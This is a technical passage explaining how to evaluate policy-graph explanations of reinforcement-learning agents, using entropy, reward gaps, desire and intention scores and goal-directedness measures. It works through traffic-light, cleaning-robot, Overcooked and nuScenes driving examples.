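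Kakade and Langford give an extreme example of stakes that an agent can't detect from experience. Their agent has to move along a chain of states to a goal, but two of its three actions take it backwards. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then, it has no evidence that any action is better than another.

An analyst can also get the reward wrong. For example, they might correctly value going up on green and red but wrongly believe that the agent earns a point for going left on yellow. Graph A's surrogate goes left on only 68% of yellow lights, while graph B's does so on 91%.

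```
Graph A    0.5 · 0.316                  = 0.158
Graph B    0.5 · 0.091 + 0.05 · 0.909   = 0.091
```

B now appears to be the better graph. One false assumption about a harmless state has reversed the ranking, and weighting by visits makes the mistake count for more because yellow is so common.

Errors in the size of a reward can matter much less than errors about which actions earn one. Graph A's surrogate has no loss, whatever the values of green and red. Graph B ranks above graph C as long as the penalty for going up on red is more than about 1% of the reward for going up on green. An analyst can check whether the exact numbers matter by recomputing the losses under several plausible rewards and seeing whether the ranking changes.

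Some outcomes, such as failure rates, can stand in for a reward. Liu and colleagues record failure rates after forcing an agent to take an unusual action, but only in states that the entropy rule has already selected. An analyst with a simulator could do this in every node of the graph and use the change in the failure rate to measure what is at stake. If nobody can run the agent, a person can still say which action matters in which states without giving it a numerical value. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues base their measures on goals of this kind and warn that such goals may be biased or wrong.

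## Measuring whether the agent pursues a stated goal

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure whether an agent pursues a goal, such as going up on green or closing the vent when it is cold. They find the part of the policy graph where the goal applies and calculate how likely the agent is to carry it out.

### Desires

A desire d consists of a set of states S_d, called its region, and an action a_d wanted in those states. It is the analyst's guess about what the agent is trying to do, and the data may show that the guess is wrong. Despite the name, it makes no claim about the agent's inner workings. Montese and colleagues allow a set of actions instead of a single one, so braking and stopping can both count as giving way to a pedestrian.

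Two probabilities describe a desire.

```
P(S_d)     = Σ(s in S_d) P(s)

P(a_d|S_d) = Σ(s in S_d) P(s) · P(a_d|s) / P(S_d)
```

P(S_d) is the share of time steps in which the agent could fulfil the desire immediately. The fulfilment rate is how often it does so in those time steps. For the desire to close the greenhouse vent when it is cold, P(S_d) is 0.125 and the fulfilment rate is 0.5.

Dividing by P(S_d) prevents the fulfilment rate from shrinking just because the relevant states are rare. If only one reading in 1,000 were cold and the controller closed the vent on half of the cold readings, the fulfilment rate would still be 0.5, but the Cold state's contribution to the visitation-weighted average of action entropy would fall from 0.125 bits to 0.001. Unlike entropy, the fulfilment rate also distinguishes good behaviour from bad, since it would be zero for a controller that opened the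 vent on every cold night.

The fulfilment rate is still hard to estimate in rarely visited states. With ten visits and a true rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.16, and with one visit the estimate can only be 0 or 1.

### The traffic light again

In graph A, green has its own node and the agent always goes up there, so the desire to go up on green has a fulfilment rate of 1. Graph B has no node for green alone, so the closest region is the yellow-or-green node. The agent goes up there on one step in eleven, which gives a rate of 0.09.

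Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that neither graph can express both "go up on green" and "don't go up on red" exactly. They suggest a looser definition, in which the region includes every node that might be the colour in question, and predict that goal-based measures would then favour A. They give no figures, but the rates can be derived from the policy.

| Graph | Go up on green | Don't go up on red |
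|---|---|---|
| One node per colour | 1 | 1 |
| A: red and yellow merged | 1 | 1 |
| B: yellow and green merged | 0.09 | 1 |
| C: red and green merged | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A ties with the exact graph, which is right if only these two decisions matter. Both entropy averages rated A worse than the exact graph because A is uncertain about harmless turns. B's fault also remains visible when green is rarer. If the light were green 1% of the time, A's rate would still be 1 and B's would fall to 0.02.

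On the first column alone, C would rank slightly ahead of B. But the results for the second desire show that C's surrogate sometimes drives through red lights, and weighing one failure against the other would take a judgement about stakes that the table doesn't include.

A rate of 0.09 is also ambiguous. The agent may be ignoring green lights, or the graph may not separate green from yellow. An analyst who kept the raw log can find out which by counting actions on green before merging any states, and here the cause would be the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend storing everything observed because people may later ask new questions, which may need a new discretiser.

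### Working backwards from a desire

Most time steps fall outside the region of any desire, so fulfilment rates explain little of what the agent does. An intention, I_d(s), helps explain the steps outside these regions by giving the probability, computed from the policy graph, that an agent starting in state s will fulfil desire d.

```
I_d(s) = Σ(paths from s to some s* in S_d) P(path) · P(a_d|s*)
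```

P(path) is the product of the transition probabilities P(s′,a|s) along the path. The sum excludes any path that fulfils the desire before the path ends.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues mention a cleaning robot that should dock with its charger when its battery is low. An invented version of this example uses a graph with three nodes: Far, where the battery is low and the charger is some way off; Near, where the battery is low and the charger is within reach; and Flat, where the battery has run out and the run ends. After docking, the robot charges and then cleans until its battery is low again. The graph omits these steps and returns the robot directly to Far.

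| State | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | head for charger | Near | 0.8 |
| Far | head for charger | Flat | 0.2 |
| Near | dock | Far | 0.75 |
| Near | keep cleaning | Far | 0.25 |

The desire is to dock in Near. The robot can go back and forth between Far and Near, so there can be infinitely many paths. The algorithm therefore starts at the goal and works backwards.

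1. Set the intention to zero in every node.
2. In each node of the region, add the probability of the wanted action. Near receives 0.75.
3. Find the nodes that lead there and pass the amount back, multiplied by the probability of the transition. Far leads to Near with probability 0.8, so it receives 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.6.
4. Repeat from each node that has just received something. If the node before it is in the region, count only the transitions made by other actions. Near leads to Far whether or not the robot docks, but only the "keep cleaning" quarter counts, so Near receives 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.15.
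5. Stop following a path when the amount it carries drops below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

| Round | Added to Near | Added to Far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Total | 0.937 | 0.750 |

Flat has no path to the goal, so its intention is zero. We can check the totals by solving I(Near) = 0.75 + 0.25 · I(Far) and I(Far) = 0.8 · I(Near), which gives I(Near) = 0.9375 and I(Far) = 0.75.

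The restriction in step 4 makes the result a probability. If the algorithm also passed amounts back through the docking transition, the value for Near would be 3.75, the expected number of times the robot docks before its battery runs out.

The same numbers can answer a question about a single action. To explain why an agent took action a in state s, the researchers check whether a is expected to raise the intention:

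```
Expected change = Σ(s′) P(s′|s,a) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s)
```

In Near, "keep cleaning" lowers the robot's intention from 0.9375 to 0.75, so docking can't be the reason for that action. In Far, heading for the charger has an expected change of 0.8 · 0.9375 − 0.75 = 0, although it is plainly the way to get charged. The expected change is zero in any state outside the region where the agent has only ever taken one action, because the intention there is already the average over what follows that action. For such cases the researchers have a second test, which treats the action as a gamble and measures the chance that the intention rises, here 80%.

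### The commitment threshold and the two scores

A very low intention value is a poor basis for an explanation, because people tend to overrate small probabilities. The analyst therefore sets a commitment threshold, C, the lowest value at which they will say that the agent intends to fulfil a desire. Two scores then summarise the whole graph.

```
Attributed intention probability = Σ(s with I_d(s) ≥ C) P(s)

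Expected intention = Σ(s with I_d(s) ≥ C) P(s) · I_d(s) / attributed intention probability
```

The first metric is the share of time steps in which the analyst can attribute the intention to the agent, and the researchers use it to estimate interpretability. The second is the probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the analyst has attributed it, and they use it to estimate reliability.

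An average run of the cleaning robot has five steps in Far, four in Near and one in Flat.

| C | States with the intention | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Far and Near | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | Near | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | None | 0 | Undefined |

Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. It also raises the lowest possible second score, because that score averages only values at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an expected intention of 0.6 is close to the worst possible result.

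Expected intention is also a forecast made from the graph, so it relies on the Markov assumption. The forecast would be wrong if the robot kept cleaning only when it had already skipped the charger once. An analyst with spare runs could test the forecast by counting how often the robot docks after a step in which it supposedly intends to.

### Goals that keep coming round

At the traffic light, the intention to go up on green tends to 1 over time, a problem that the fulfilment rate avoids. The light turns green on 5% of steps, whatever the agent does, so the chance that the agent will have gone up on green within T steps is 1 − 0.95^T, which tends to 1 as T grows. In graph B, the agent goes up on one in eleven of the yellow-or-green steps, which make up 55% of the total. That is also 5% of all steps, so the chance again tends to 1.

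The full sum over paths is therefore 1 at every node of both graphs and of the exact graph, so any differences come from the cut-off.

| Graph | Node | Full sum | Cut-off 0.0001 | Cut-off 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node per colour | Green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One node per colour | Red, yellow (each) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| A | Green | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Red or yellow | 1 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| B | Yellow or green | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
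| B | Red | 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

With C = 0.5 and the usual cut-off, the attributed intention probability is 1 for A, 0 for B and only 0.05 for the exact graph, which describes the agent better than A does. The method looks clearly successful when only A and B are compared. With the smaller cut-off, the probability is 1 for all three.

The cut-off has this effect because it applies to each path separately. In A, the only way to wait for a green light is to stay in the red-or-yellow node, and that path stays above the cut-off for 122 steps. In the exact graph, the same wait is divided among the possible sequences of red and yellow. Each sequence has a much smaller probability, and none stays above the cut-off for more than nine steps. The cut-off therefore acts as a time limit that gets shorter as the graph gets more detailed. Splitting a node into identical copies would lower the intentions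 that pass through it, much as it can distort a uniform average.

A fixed time limit would be easier to interpret, but it wouldn't distinguish the two graphs at a red light, because both describe an agent that goes up on 5% of steps. With a limit of ten steps, for example, the intention on red would be 0.40 in both B and A's red-or-yellow node. The graphs differ in the fulfilment rate in the region itself, which is 1 in one graph and 0.09 in the other.

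Recurrence matters most when the agent has to act correctly the first time. The full sum for "close the vent when it is cold" is 1 in all three greenhouse nodes, because another cold night always comes and the controller closes the vent on half of them, but the seedlings may have frozen by then. For a goal like this, an analyst should look at what the agent does at the next opportunity. The intention is informative only if the graph has a node, like the robot's Flat, from which the agent never gets another opportunity.

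### Where frequent states still dominate

The attributed intention probability is a sum of visitation probabilities, so a critical state adds very little if the agent rarely visits it. Explaining one additional common state would raise the score more than explaining every rare emergency.

Frequent states also dominate the fulfilment rate within a region. Suppose, as before, that the greenhouse controller opens the vent on cold nights only if they are damp. If half of all cold nights are damp, the fulfilment rate for closing the vent is 0.5. If a tenth are damp, the rate rises to 0.9, although the controller still freezes the seedlings on every damp night. Giving damp and dry nights equal weight would keep the rate at 0.5 in both climates, but an analyst could then change the rate by dividing dry nights into more nodes. Separate desires for damp and dry cold nights would reveal the failure,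 with rates of 0 and 1 respectively, but an analyst would have to suspect that humidity matters before writing them.

To combine several desires, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues take the highest intention in each state and compute the same two scores from it. This can understate how likely the agent is to fulfil at least one desire. If an agent has a 0.4 probability of fulfilling each of two desires and never fulfils both, it has a 0.8 probability of fulfilling one of them, but the combined intention is only 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. More seriously, one easily fulfilled desire can produce high scores even when the rest of the agent's behaviour is unexplained. Suppose an analyst using the exact traffic-light graph registers a single desire, to go left on yellow. The agent always does this, and yellow is never far away, so every node passes the threshold. The attributed intention probability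 is 1 and the expected intention is 0.998, yet the analyst has learned nothing about what the agent does on red or green.

### Hazards nobody has named

These scores can reveal a hazard only if someone has described it. In their driving study, Montese and colleagues described hazards as "unsafe desires", whose regions are critical states and whose actions are the wrong ones to take there, so a high fulfilment rate is bad. In one of them, the region is driving at medium or high speed with a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are everything except braking.

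The researchers' list of desires had gaps. For example, it didn't include avoiding obstacles, so when another vehicle cut into the car's lane and the car braked, the best reason available from the graph was a very small contribution to changing lanes. The researchers recognised this gap because they could watch the scene, and nobody would have noticed it from the overall scores.

A program could look for goals automatically, for example by finding low-entropy states, in which the agent is unusually decisive. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that goals found by statistics alone may be spurious and can lead to nonsensical explanations. At the traffic light, the low-entropy rule would pick out "go left on yellow", which brings no reward. They add that a person would still have to work out why a goal found this way is desirable, whereas someone who proposes a goal already knows.

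This is a fair objection to fully automatic discovery, but it doesn't help an analyst who forgot about obstacles. For that case, the researchers offer a revision procedure. The analyst runs the agent, or simulates it by sampling from the graph, then plots every intention over time and looks more closely if either of two patterns appears.

- In an unintentional region, no intention reaches the threshold for a long stretch. The agent may have no goal there, or it may have one that nobody has registered.
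- In an unfulfilled region, an intention builds up but then collapses, or stays high for a long time without the agent acting on it. A conflicting goal may have taken priority, the agent may be behaving irrationally, or the discretiser may have merged situations in which the agent behaves differently.

The analyst can then add a desire, rank the existing ones, change the discretiser or repair the agent. The researchers offer the timeline as a quicker alternative to inspecting every node that has no intention, but it shows each state only as often as the agent visits it. A 400-step run would usually miss a state that occurs on one step in 10,000, and a hazard that lasts a single step won't appear as a long stretch on the timeline. Inspecting the nodes one by one covers rare states as thoroughly as common ones, but takes longer and may turn up many nodes that the agent visited only once. Both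 methods also miss any state that an unrelated desire already covers, like the green light in the "go left on yellow" example.

### Wanting a goal and being able to reach it

A low intention can mean that the agent isn't trying or that the environment makes the goal hard to reach. Montese traces this ambiguity to the definition of intention, which multiplies the probabilities of the agent's choices, P(a|s), by those of the environment's responses, P(s′|s,a). The proposed solution, still in progress, is the potential intention, which is the highest intention the agent could attain if it were free to choose every action until it achieved the desire.

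The cleaning robot has an intention of 0.75 in Far. Its potential intention, the value if it always docked when it could, is 0.8, because a fifth of its trips to the charger end with a flat battery. A second robot always reaches Near, but a quarter of the time it keeps cleaning there until its battery runs out. Its intention in Far is also 0.75, but its potential intention is 1.

| | Intention in Far | Potential intention in Far | Ratio |
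|---|---|---|---|
| First robot | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Second robot | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The first robot needs a bigger battery or a closer charger. The second needs a better policy.

A policy graph contains only actions that the agent has tried, so a potential intention computed from it can be too low if the agent never took a better action. The computed value can also be too high. If the agent tried an unusual action once and it happened to work, the graph records that action as certain to work, and a maximum over actions will pick it. This error is again most likely in rarely visited states.

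Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison earlier, in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, to judge whether harm, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, was deliberate or accidental. For a given state, they compute the probability of the harmful event under the reasonable policies that make it most and least likely, then see where the agent's own probability falls between the two.

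```
Scope of agency(s)    = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

Intention-quotient(s) = (P_agent(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))
```

Either robot could avoid docking altogether, so P_min is zero and the quotients equal the ratios in the table.

For a recorded run, Cano Córdoba and colleagues weight each state's quotient by its scope of agency, so steps where the car could do nothing about the collision hardly count. This is close to weighting states by how critical they are, but it doesn't require a reward. The average still covers only the states in that run. If the result is inconclusive, they generate variations, such as a slower car or a pedestrian who is visible earlier, and average over those too. How much a rare situation counts then depends on which variations the analyst includes, not on how often it occurs on the road.

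The method needs a full model of the environment, and the choice of "reasonable" policies affects the result. The researchers exclude cars that stop for no reason, since almost any driver would look reckless by comparison. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which uses the same framework, specifies that the agent has unlimited time to reach the goal, so recurring goals are a problem here as well. An agent that went up on one green light in a hundred would eventually reach the goal, and its quotient would be 1.

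### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it has a given goal, rather than whether it will reach that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines MEG in three steps. First, we state the goal as a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. Second, for each level of success an agent could have, we construct the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible otherwise. Third, we take whichever of these policies predicts the agent best and compare it with guessing at random.

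```
MEG = max(β) E_agent[ Σ(t) ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/K) ) ]
```

K is the number of actions, and π_β is the predicting policy. When β is zero, π_β picks actions at random, and as β grows, it favours better actions more strongly. In the paper's example, a mouse can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is 0.28 bits (0.19 in the paper's natural logarithms). If it always moves towards the cheese, it gets the maximum score of 1 bit.

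The expectation is over the agent's own behaviour, so each state counts as often as the agent visits it. In the traffic light example, the goal is the reward used earlier, 1 for going up on green and −1 for going up on red. On green, the goal predicts "up" with certainty, a gain of log₂ 4 = 2 bits over a random guess. On red, it rules out one of the four actions, a gain of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. On yellow, it favours no action, so the gain is zero.

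```
MEG per step = 0.05 · 2 + 0.45 · 0.415 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.287 bits
```

Another agent behaves the same way on red and yellow but always goes left on green, so it never earns the reward. In the next table, green becomes rarer while the ratio of yellow to red stays at 50:45.

| Share of steps that are green | Original agent | Agent that ignores green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.287 | 0.095 | 67% |
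| 1% | 0.215 | 0.158 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.6% |

At 5%, MEG clearly distinguishes the second agent from the original, because a wrong prediction on green lowers the score more than a right one on red raises it. At 0.01%, the two agents are almost indistinguishable. The fulfilment rate for going up on green is 1 for the original agent and 0 for the second in every row.

MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it, since β can be negative. An agent that drove through every red light and refused every green one, choosing evenly among the other three actions, would score 0.92 bits, more than three times the careful agent's score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this and suggests making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

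Easy goals also score low. In the paper's grid-world tests, widening the target from one square to four lowered the score of the best policy, because reaching the target became weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. For the same reason, staying put on a red light scores low even if going up is a serious hazard. An agent acting at random would avoid going up three times out of four.

According to the paper, two almost identical policies can get very different scores because the score depends on where the agent spends its time. The policies may differ only in their first action but spend the rest of the run in different places. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the environment, whereas a policy graph needs only a log.

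MEG can search over many possible goals, but only those that depend on variables the analyst has chosen to measure. If the agent's real goal depends on something else, the score can be misleadingly low. But if the analyst adds variables that include the agent's own actions, and the set of possible goals is flexible enough, every policy that always picks the same action in the same state gets the maximum score, because some goal will always amount to "do exactly what this agent does".

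## What tests in a cooking game and in driving data found

Researchers have tried these measures on agents that play the cooking game Overcooked and on a car recorded in city traffic. Both sets of tests include visitation-weighted entropy and goal-based scores, but neither includes a uniform average. The Overcooked tests also include the reward gap.

### Four descriptions of the same cook

Two agents share a kitchen in Overcooked. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. They earn points only when a soup is delivered, and both get the same points no matter which one delivers it. At each step an agent moves in one of four directions, interacts with whatever is in front of it, or stays still.

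Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used five kitchen layouts and published entropies for three. Simple is a cramped room with one pot. Unident_s puts the agents in separate areas, where each can cook and serve alone. In Random 0, a counter also separates the agents, but only one side has the pots and the serving point, so the agent on the other side must pass onions and dishes across it.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained new agents for each layout. Two of them, PPO 1 and PPO 2, learned together through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. A third, the imitator, copies recorded human play, and a fourth, the collaborator, learned through PPO to work with the imitator. A random agent paired with PPO 2 serves as a baseline. The researchers say they stopped training before the policies had settled, so the agents sometimes behave erratically.

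The researchers watched 1,500 episodes and built policy graphs with four discretisers. Discretiser 1 records what the agent is holding, the state of each pot and the next move towards each kind of item. Discretiser 2 adds what the partner is holding, discretiser 3 instead adds the partner's direction, and discretiser 4 adds both. The next table shows how the visitation-weighted entropies change from discretiser 1 to discretiser 4.

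| Layout | Agent | Action entropy | Next-state entropy | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | PPO 1 | 1.68 → 1.43 | 0.44 → 1.02 | 2.13 → 2.45 |
| Simple | Collaborator | 1.46 → 1.31 | 0.52 → 0.90 | 1.98 → 2.21 |
| Random 0 | PPO 1 | 1.03 → 0.93 | 0.50 → 0.75 | 1.54 → 1.68 |
| Random 0 | Collaborator | 1.70 → 1.49 | 0.48 → 0.91 | 2.17 → 2.40 |
| Unident_s | PPO 1 | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 1.06 | 1.37 → 1.89 |
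| Unident_s | Collaborator | 1.86 → 1.74 | 0.27 → 0.76 | 2.14 → 2.49 |

Action entropy falls in every row, as expected, because discretiser 4 refines discretiser 1. The size of the fall is more informative: only 0.01 to 0.03 bits for the random agent, which ignores its partner, and 0.06 to 0.25 bits for the trained agents, so most of them seem to respond to their partners. Among the trained agents, the fall is smallest for PPO 1 in Unident_s, where an agent can manage without its partner.

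Next-state entropy rises because the richer graphs must also predict what the partner will do. It rises by more than action entropy falls, so the total is lowest for discretiser 1 in all six rows. An analyst would therefore always choose the simplest discretiser by minimising state entropy and the richest by minimising action entropy.

### Lower entropy and a surrogate that scores nothing

Discretisers 2 and 3 make a better test of action entropy because neither refines the other, so either could have the lower entropy. The clearest mismatch between action entropy and the reward gap is for the collaborator in Random 0. The printed gaps appear to have the opposite sign to the formula, so the surrogate's score is the printed gap plus the pair's mean score of 107.99.

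| Discretiser | Action entropy | Printed reward gap | Surrogate's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | −107.99 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | −107.99 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 108.60 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 8.61 | 116.60 |

Discretiser 2 has lower action entropy than discretiser 3, but its surrogate couldn't deliver soup and earned no reward, while discretiser 3's surrogate did as well as the original agent. An analyst choosing between the two by weighted action entropy would pick discretiser 2.

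The paper doesn't explain the failure, but the collaborator's idle time may account for discretiser 2's lower entropy. The collaborator spends 80% of its time in this kitchen waiting for onions, so those steps carry 80% of the weight in the average. If discretiser 2 made them 0.1 bits more predictable than discretiser 3 did, and the other steps were equally predictable, its average would be 0.08 bits lower, which is the whole difference between the two. The score depends on the other steps, where the agent has to get a whole sequence right. A surrogate that always gets stuck at one point before the first delivery scores zero, however well it copies the rest of the agent's behaviour.

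This explanation is untested because the researchers don't report entropy separately for waiting and working. The published figures also don't show whether a uniform average would have ranked the two graphs correctly.

Mismatches are fairly common in the rest of the table, though mostly much smaller. The four discretisers form six pairs for each agent in each layout, or 36 pairs for the trained agents. Nine of these have a tie on one measure or the other. In 19 of the remaining 27, the discretiser with lower action entropy also has the smaller absolute reward gap. The two measures agree in all 12 pairs from Simple, but in only 7 of the 15 from the other two layouts, which is no better than chance.

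These counts are rough, partly because the reward gaps are flawed. All twelve gaps for PPO 1 are whole percentages of its pair's mean score, between 1% and 5%, so they probably come from rounded figures. In Unident_s the four gaps are identical, at 7.58 points out of 757.71, and rounding could hide differences of several points between them. The collaborator's gaps in Unident_s are flawed for a different reason. The researchers found that the imitator does all the work there, so the pair's score is a poor measure of the collaborator, and a surrogate could copy the collaborator badly without losing many points.

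Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see a correlation between action entropy and the reward gap but call the results inconclusive because the gap varies so much. That judgment seems right. The Random 0 result shows that the mismatch in the traffic-light example can also happen with a trained agent, but six combinations of agent and layout are too few to show how often.

### Goals in the kitchen

The researchers also registered three kinds of desire: to put an onion in an empty pot, to add one to a pot that already has some, and to deliver soup. They then computed the two intention scores with discretiser 1 and a commitment threshold of 0.5.

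In Random 0, the analyst can attribute an intention to PPO 1 77% of the time, and the expected intention is 91%. In Simple, where its pair scores almost as many points, the analyst can attribute an intention to it only about 15% of the time. PPO 1 specialises in serving there and seems idle most of the time, so the low score reflects its role and the short list of desires as much as any fault in the agent or the graph. The analyst attributes no intentions to the agents on the other side of the counter in Random 0, because they can't reach a pot or the serving point. The researchers suggest adding desires that suit these agents, such as putting an onion on the counter.

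The random agent shows why an analyst must read the two scores together. Its expected intention in Simple is also high, because in a few states random moves will eventually complete one of the tasks. But those states make up less than 0.1% of its time, fewer than 600 steps in the whole log. Multiplying the two scores gives the share of time in which the analyst can name an intention and expect the agent to fulfil it. That share is 70% for PPO 1 in Random 0 and below 0.1% for the random agent.

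But the goal-based scores don't show which discretiser is best. The researchers plotted both scores for the collaborator at a range of thresholds. In Simple, discretisers 1 and 2 do better on these scores, although discretiser 4 has the lowest action entropy and by far the smallest reward gap (7.36 points, compared with 60.96 for discretiser 1). In Random 0, the four discretisers look nearly the same, even though two of the surrogates earn no reward and the other two match or beat the original.

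This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to account for the stakes of decisions, which entropy does not capture. One reason may be that a graph can get a high combined score by describing cooking well, even if it describes delivery badly. The calculation also does not test whether a surrogate can do what the graph predicts.

The desires were more useful for diagnosing particular agents. In Unident_s, they showed that the collaborator never reached a state where it could complete any of the three tasks, a problem hidden by its pair's respectable score of 102. In one run in Random 0, a plot of the collaborator's intentions was flat from about step 200 to step 280. The researchers checked the game and found both pots full of soup and the imitator putting more onions on the counter instead of the dish the collaborator needed.

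In one state from Simple, the collaborator is holding a dish in front of a finished pot, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate its intention to deliver soup as 0.505. With a threshold of 0.5, the analyst would say that the collaborator intends to deliver, but with 0.51 they would not. The researchers traced the low value to the imitator, which is close to the dishes and often picks one up. The imitator then can't go on cooking until it has used the dish, so the collaborator often lets it serve instead.

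### Safe and unsafe desires on the road

Montese and colleagues applied the method to nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from a sensor-equipped car in Boston and Singapore. They used 830 scenes of about 20 seconds each, roughly four and a half hours of driving, with two frames per second. The data has no labels for the car's actions, so they inferred them from its speed, acceleration and steering.

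The safe desires include keeping to a lane, turning, changing lanes, and slowing or stopping for traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The unsafe desires are to accelerate towards a cyclist or motorcyclist at high speed, to accelerate near pedestrians at low speed, to fail to brake for pedestrians at medium or high speed, and to fail to brake or stop at a stop sign. The threshold is again 0.5.

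| Desires | Attributed intention probability | Expected intention |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |

Adding the unsafe desires to the safe ones raises the first score by only 0.3 percentage points. The two groups must therefore overlap about 5.9% of the time, so nearly every state with an unsafe intention also has a safe one. Listing the unsafe desires separately reveals behaviour that leaves almost no trace in the combined scores.

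The 6.2% is not the share of time the car drove dangerously. The desires "approach stop sign" and "ignore stop sign" both apply when the car is moving near a stop sign with no relevant traffic light. Braking or stopping fulfils the first, and any other action fulfils the second. The car can fulfil only one of them in a single frame, but their expected intentions, 83.6% and 90.2%, can both be high because the car spends several frames near the sign. If it rolls forward for half a second and then brakes, it fulfils both.

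The researchers suggest the car often makes a "rolling stop", slowing down without halting. Their scores don't distinguish this from a normal stop that begins a moment after the sign comes into range. Scoring each approach as a whole, by whether the car halted before passing the sign, would test this more directly.

The pedestrian results have a similar problem. The car fulfils an attributed intention to ignore pedestrians at medium or high speed 85.5% of the time, but the definition counts anyone on the roadway in view of the front camera. The researchers note that some of these people may be outside the car's lane, or may be construction workers or police officers directing traffic.

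### A graph without pedestrians

The 2025 study reports no entropies, but the master's thesis it is based on does. Montese (2024), in *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, compared six discretisers on the same 830 scenes. The D0 versions leave out pedestrians, two-wheeled vehicles and the car's progress along its lane. D1 includes all three, and D2 adds how long the car has been standing still. The "a" versions record only whether the car is moving, while the "b" versions record four levels of speed.

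| Discretiser | Nodes | State entropy | Action entropy | Any intention attributed | Unsafe intention attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0a | 562 | 2.60 | 1.54 | 69.5% | 0% |
| D0b | 936 | 2.58 | 1.48 | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| D1a | 1,389 | 2.77 | 1.44 | 80.5% | 0.7% |
| D1b | 2,153 | 2.62 | 1.34 | 80.9% | 1.4% |
| D2a | 1,678 | 2.78 | 1.43 | 80.8% | 0.7% |
| D2b | 2,442 | 2.63 | 1.33 | 81.2% | 1.4% |

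State entropy is lowest for D0b, while the intention scores favour D2b. Montese leaves users to choose between D0b for predicting actions and next states and D2b for capturing intentions. But D0b has no feature for pedestrians, so an analyst who chose it would see unsafe intentions fall from 1.4% of the time to 0.1%, although the driving is the same. This is the closest these tests come to a real version of the traffic-light problem, because the graph with the better average score leaves out a distinction that someone's life could depend on.

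Action entropy and the intention scores both favour D2b, so the problem here is with state entropy. Their agreement is weak support for action entropy, however, because D2b refines D0b and D1b and so had to score at least as well as they did.

D0b's lead over D0a is also too small to trust. The Miller–Madow correction for state entropy adds about 0.08 bits to D0a and 0.11 to D0b, which eliminates the lead of 0.02. The correction is based on the thesis's count of about 33,000 frames and the number of edges in each graph.

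The thesis finds an unsafe intention at most 1.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% in the later study. These percentages depend on which desires are counted as unsafe, and that probably explains much of the difference. At stop signs, the thesis counts only the desire to set off too soon after stopping. The later study counts the desire to keep moving without braking, which alone accounts for 3.2% of the time.

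### How few frames lie behind the rare manoeuvres

D2b has 2,442 nodes, with an average of about 14 frames per node from which to estimate the probabilities of ten possible actions. Some common nodes have far more frames, so many others must have fewer. False zeros would badly distort a uniform average over the nodes.

The results for the rarest desires rest on very little data. Frames in which the car waits at a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby make up at most 0.1% of the total, or about 33. The car stayed still in all of them. Many of these frames could come from a single wait, but even if all 33 were independent, a true failure rate of almost 9% would still produce a perfect record about 5% of the time. The same limit applies to driving at high speed with a two-wheeled vehicle ahead, where the car slowed down in 60% of frames.

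Some situations never occur in the driving data. The maps contain only three yield signs, and the car never comes near one. At night the researchers found no intention either to obey or to ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the car's vision system, errors in the labels, or night scenes recorded in areas without stop signs. The last seems most likely, because there are only 99 night scenes and the thesis takes the position of stop signs from the map. Poor vision could make the car miss a sign but couldn't remove the sign from the graph. The finding therefore doesn't show how the car would behave at a stop sign after dark.

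One test in the thesis does use new data. Montese built a graph from 518 daytime scenes without rain and measured how surprising the car's actions were in other scenes, giving actions missing from the graph a very small probability. In 58 new scenes of the same kind, the average surprise was about 78 per scene, or roughly 2 per time step. The thesis doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, so this is 2 bits if the base is 2 and 2.9 bits if the logarithm is natural. Both are well above the 1.48 bits of action entropy for the same discretiser, so the entropy makes the graph look better at prediction than it is. The surprise was slightly lower at night and in rain, perhaps because those scenes were less varied. But this score also averages over time steps, so it can't show how well the graph predicts rare manoeuvres.

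More data would help, and Montese recommends nuPlan, a 1,500-hour driving dataset from the provider of nuScenes. Unlike nuScenes, it includes the colours of traffic lights. If the rare situations were equally common in nuPlan, it would contain about 10,000 frames of them, compared with 33 in nuScenes.

### Comparisons still missing

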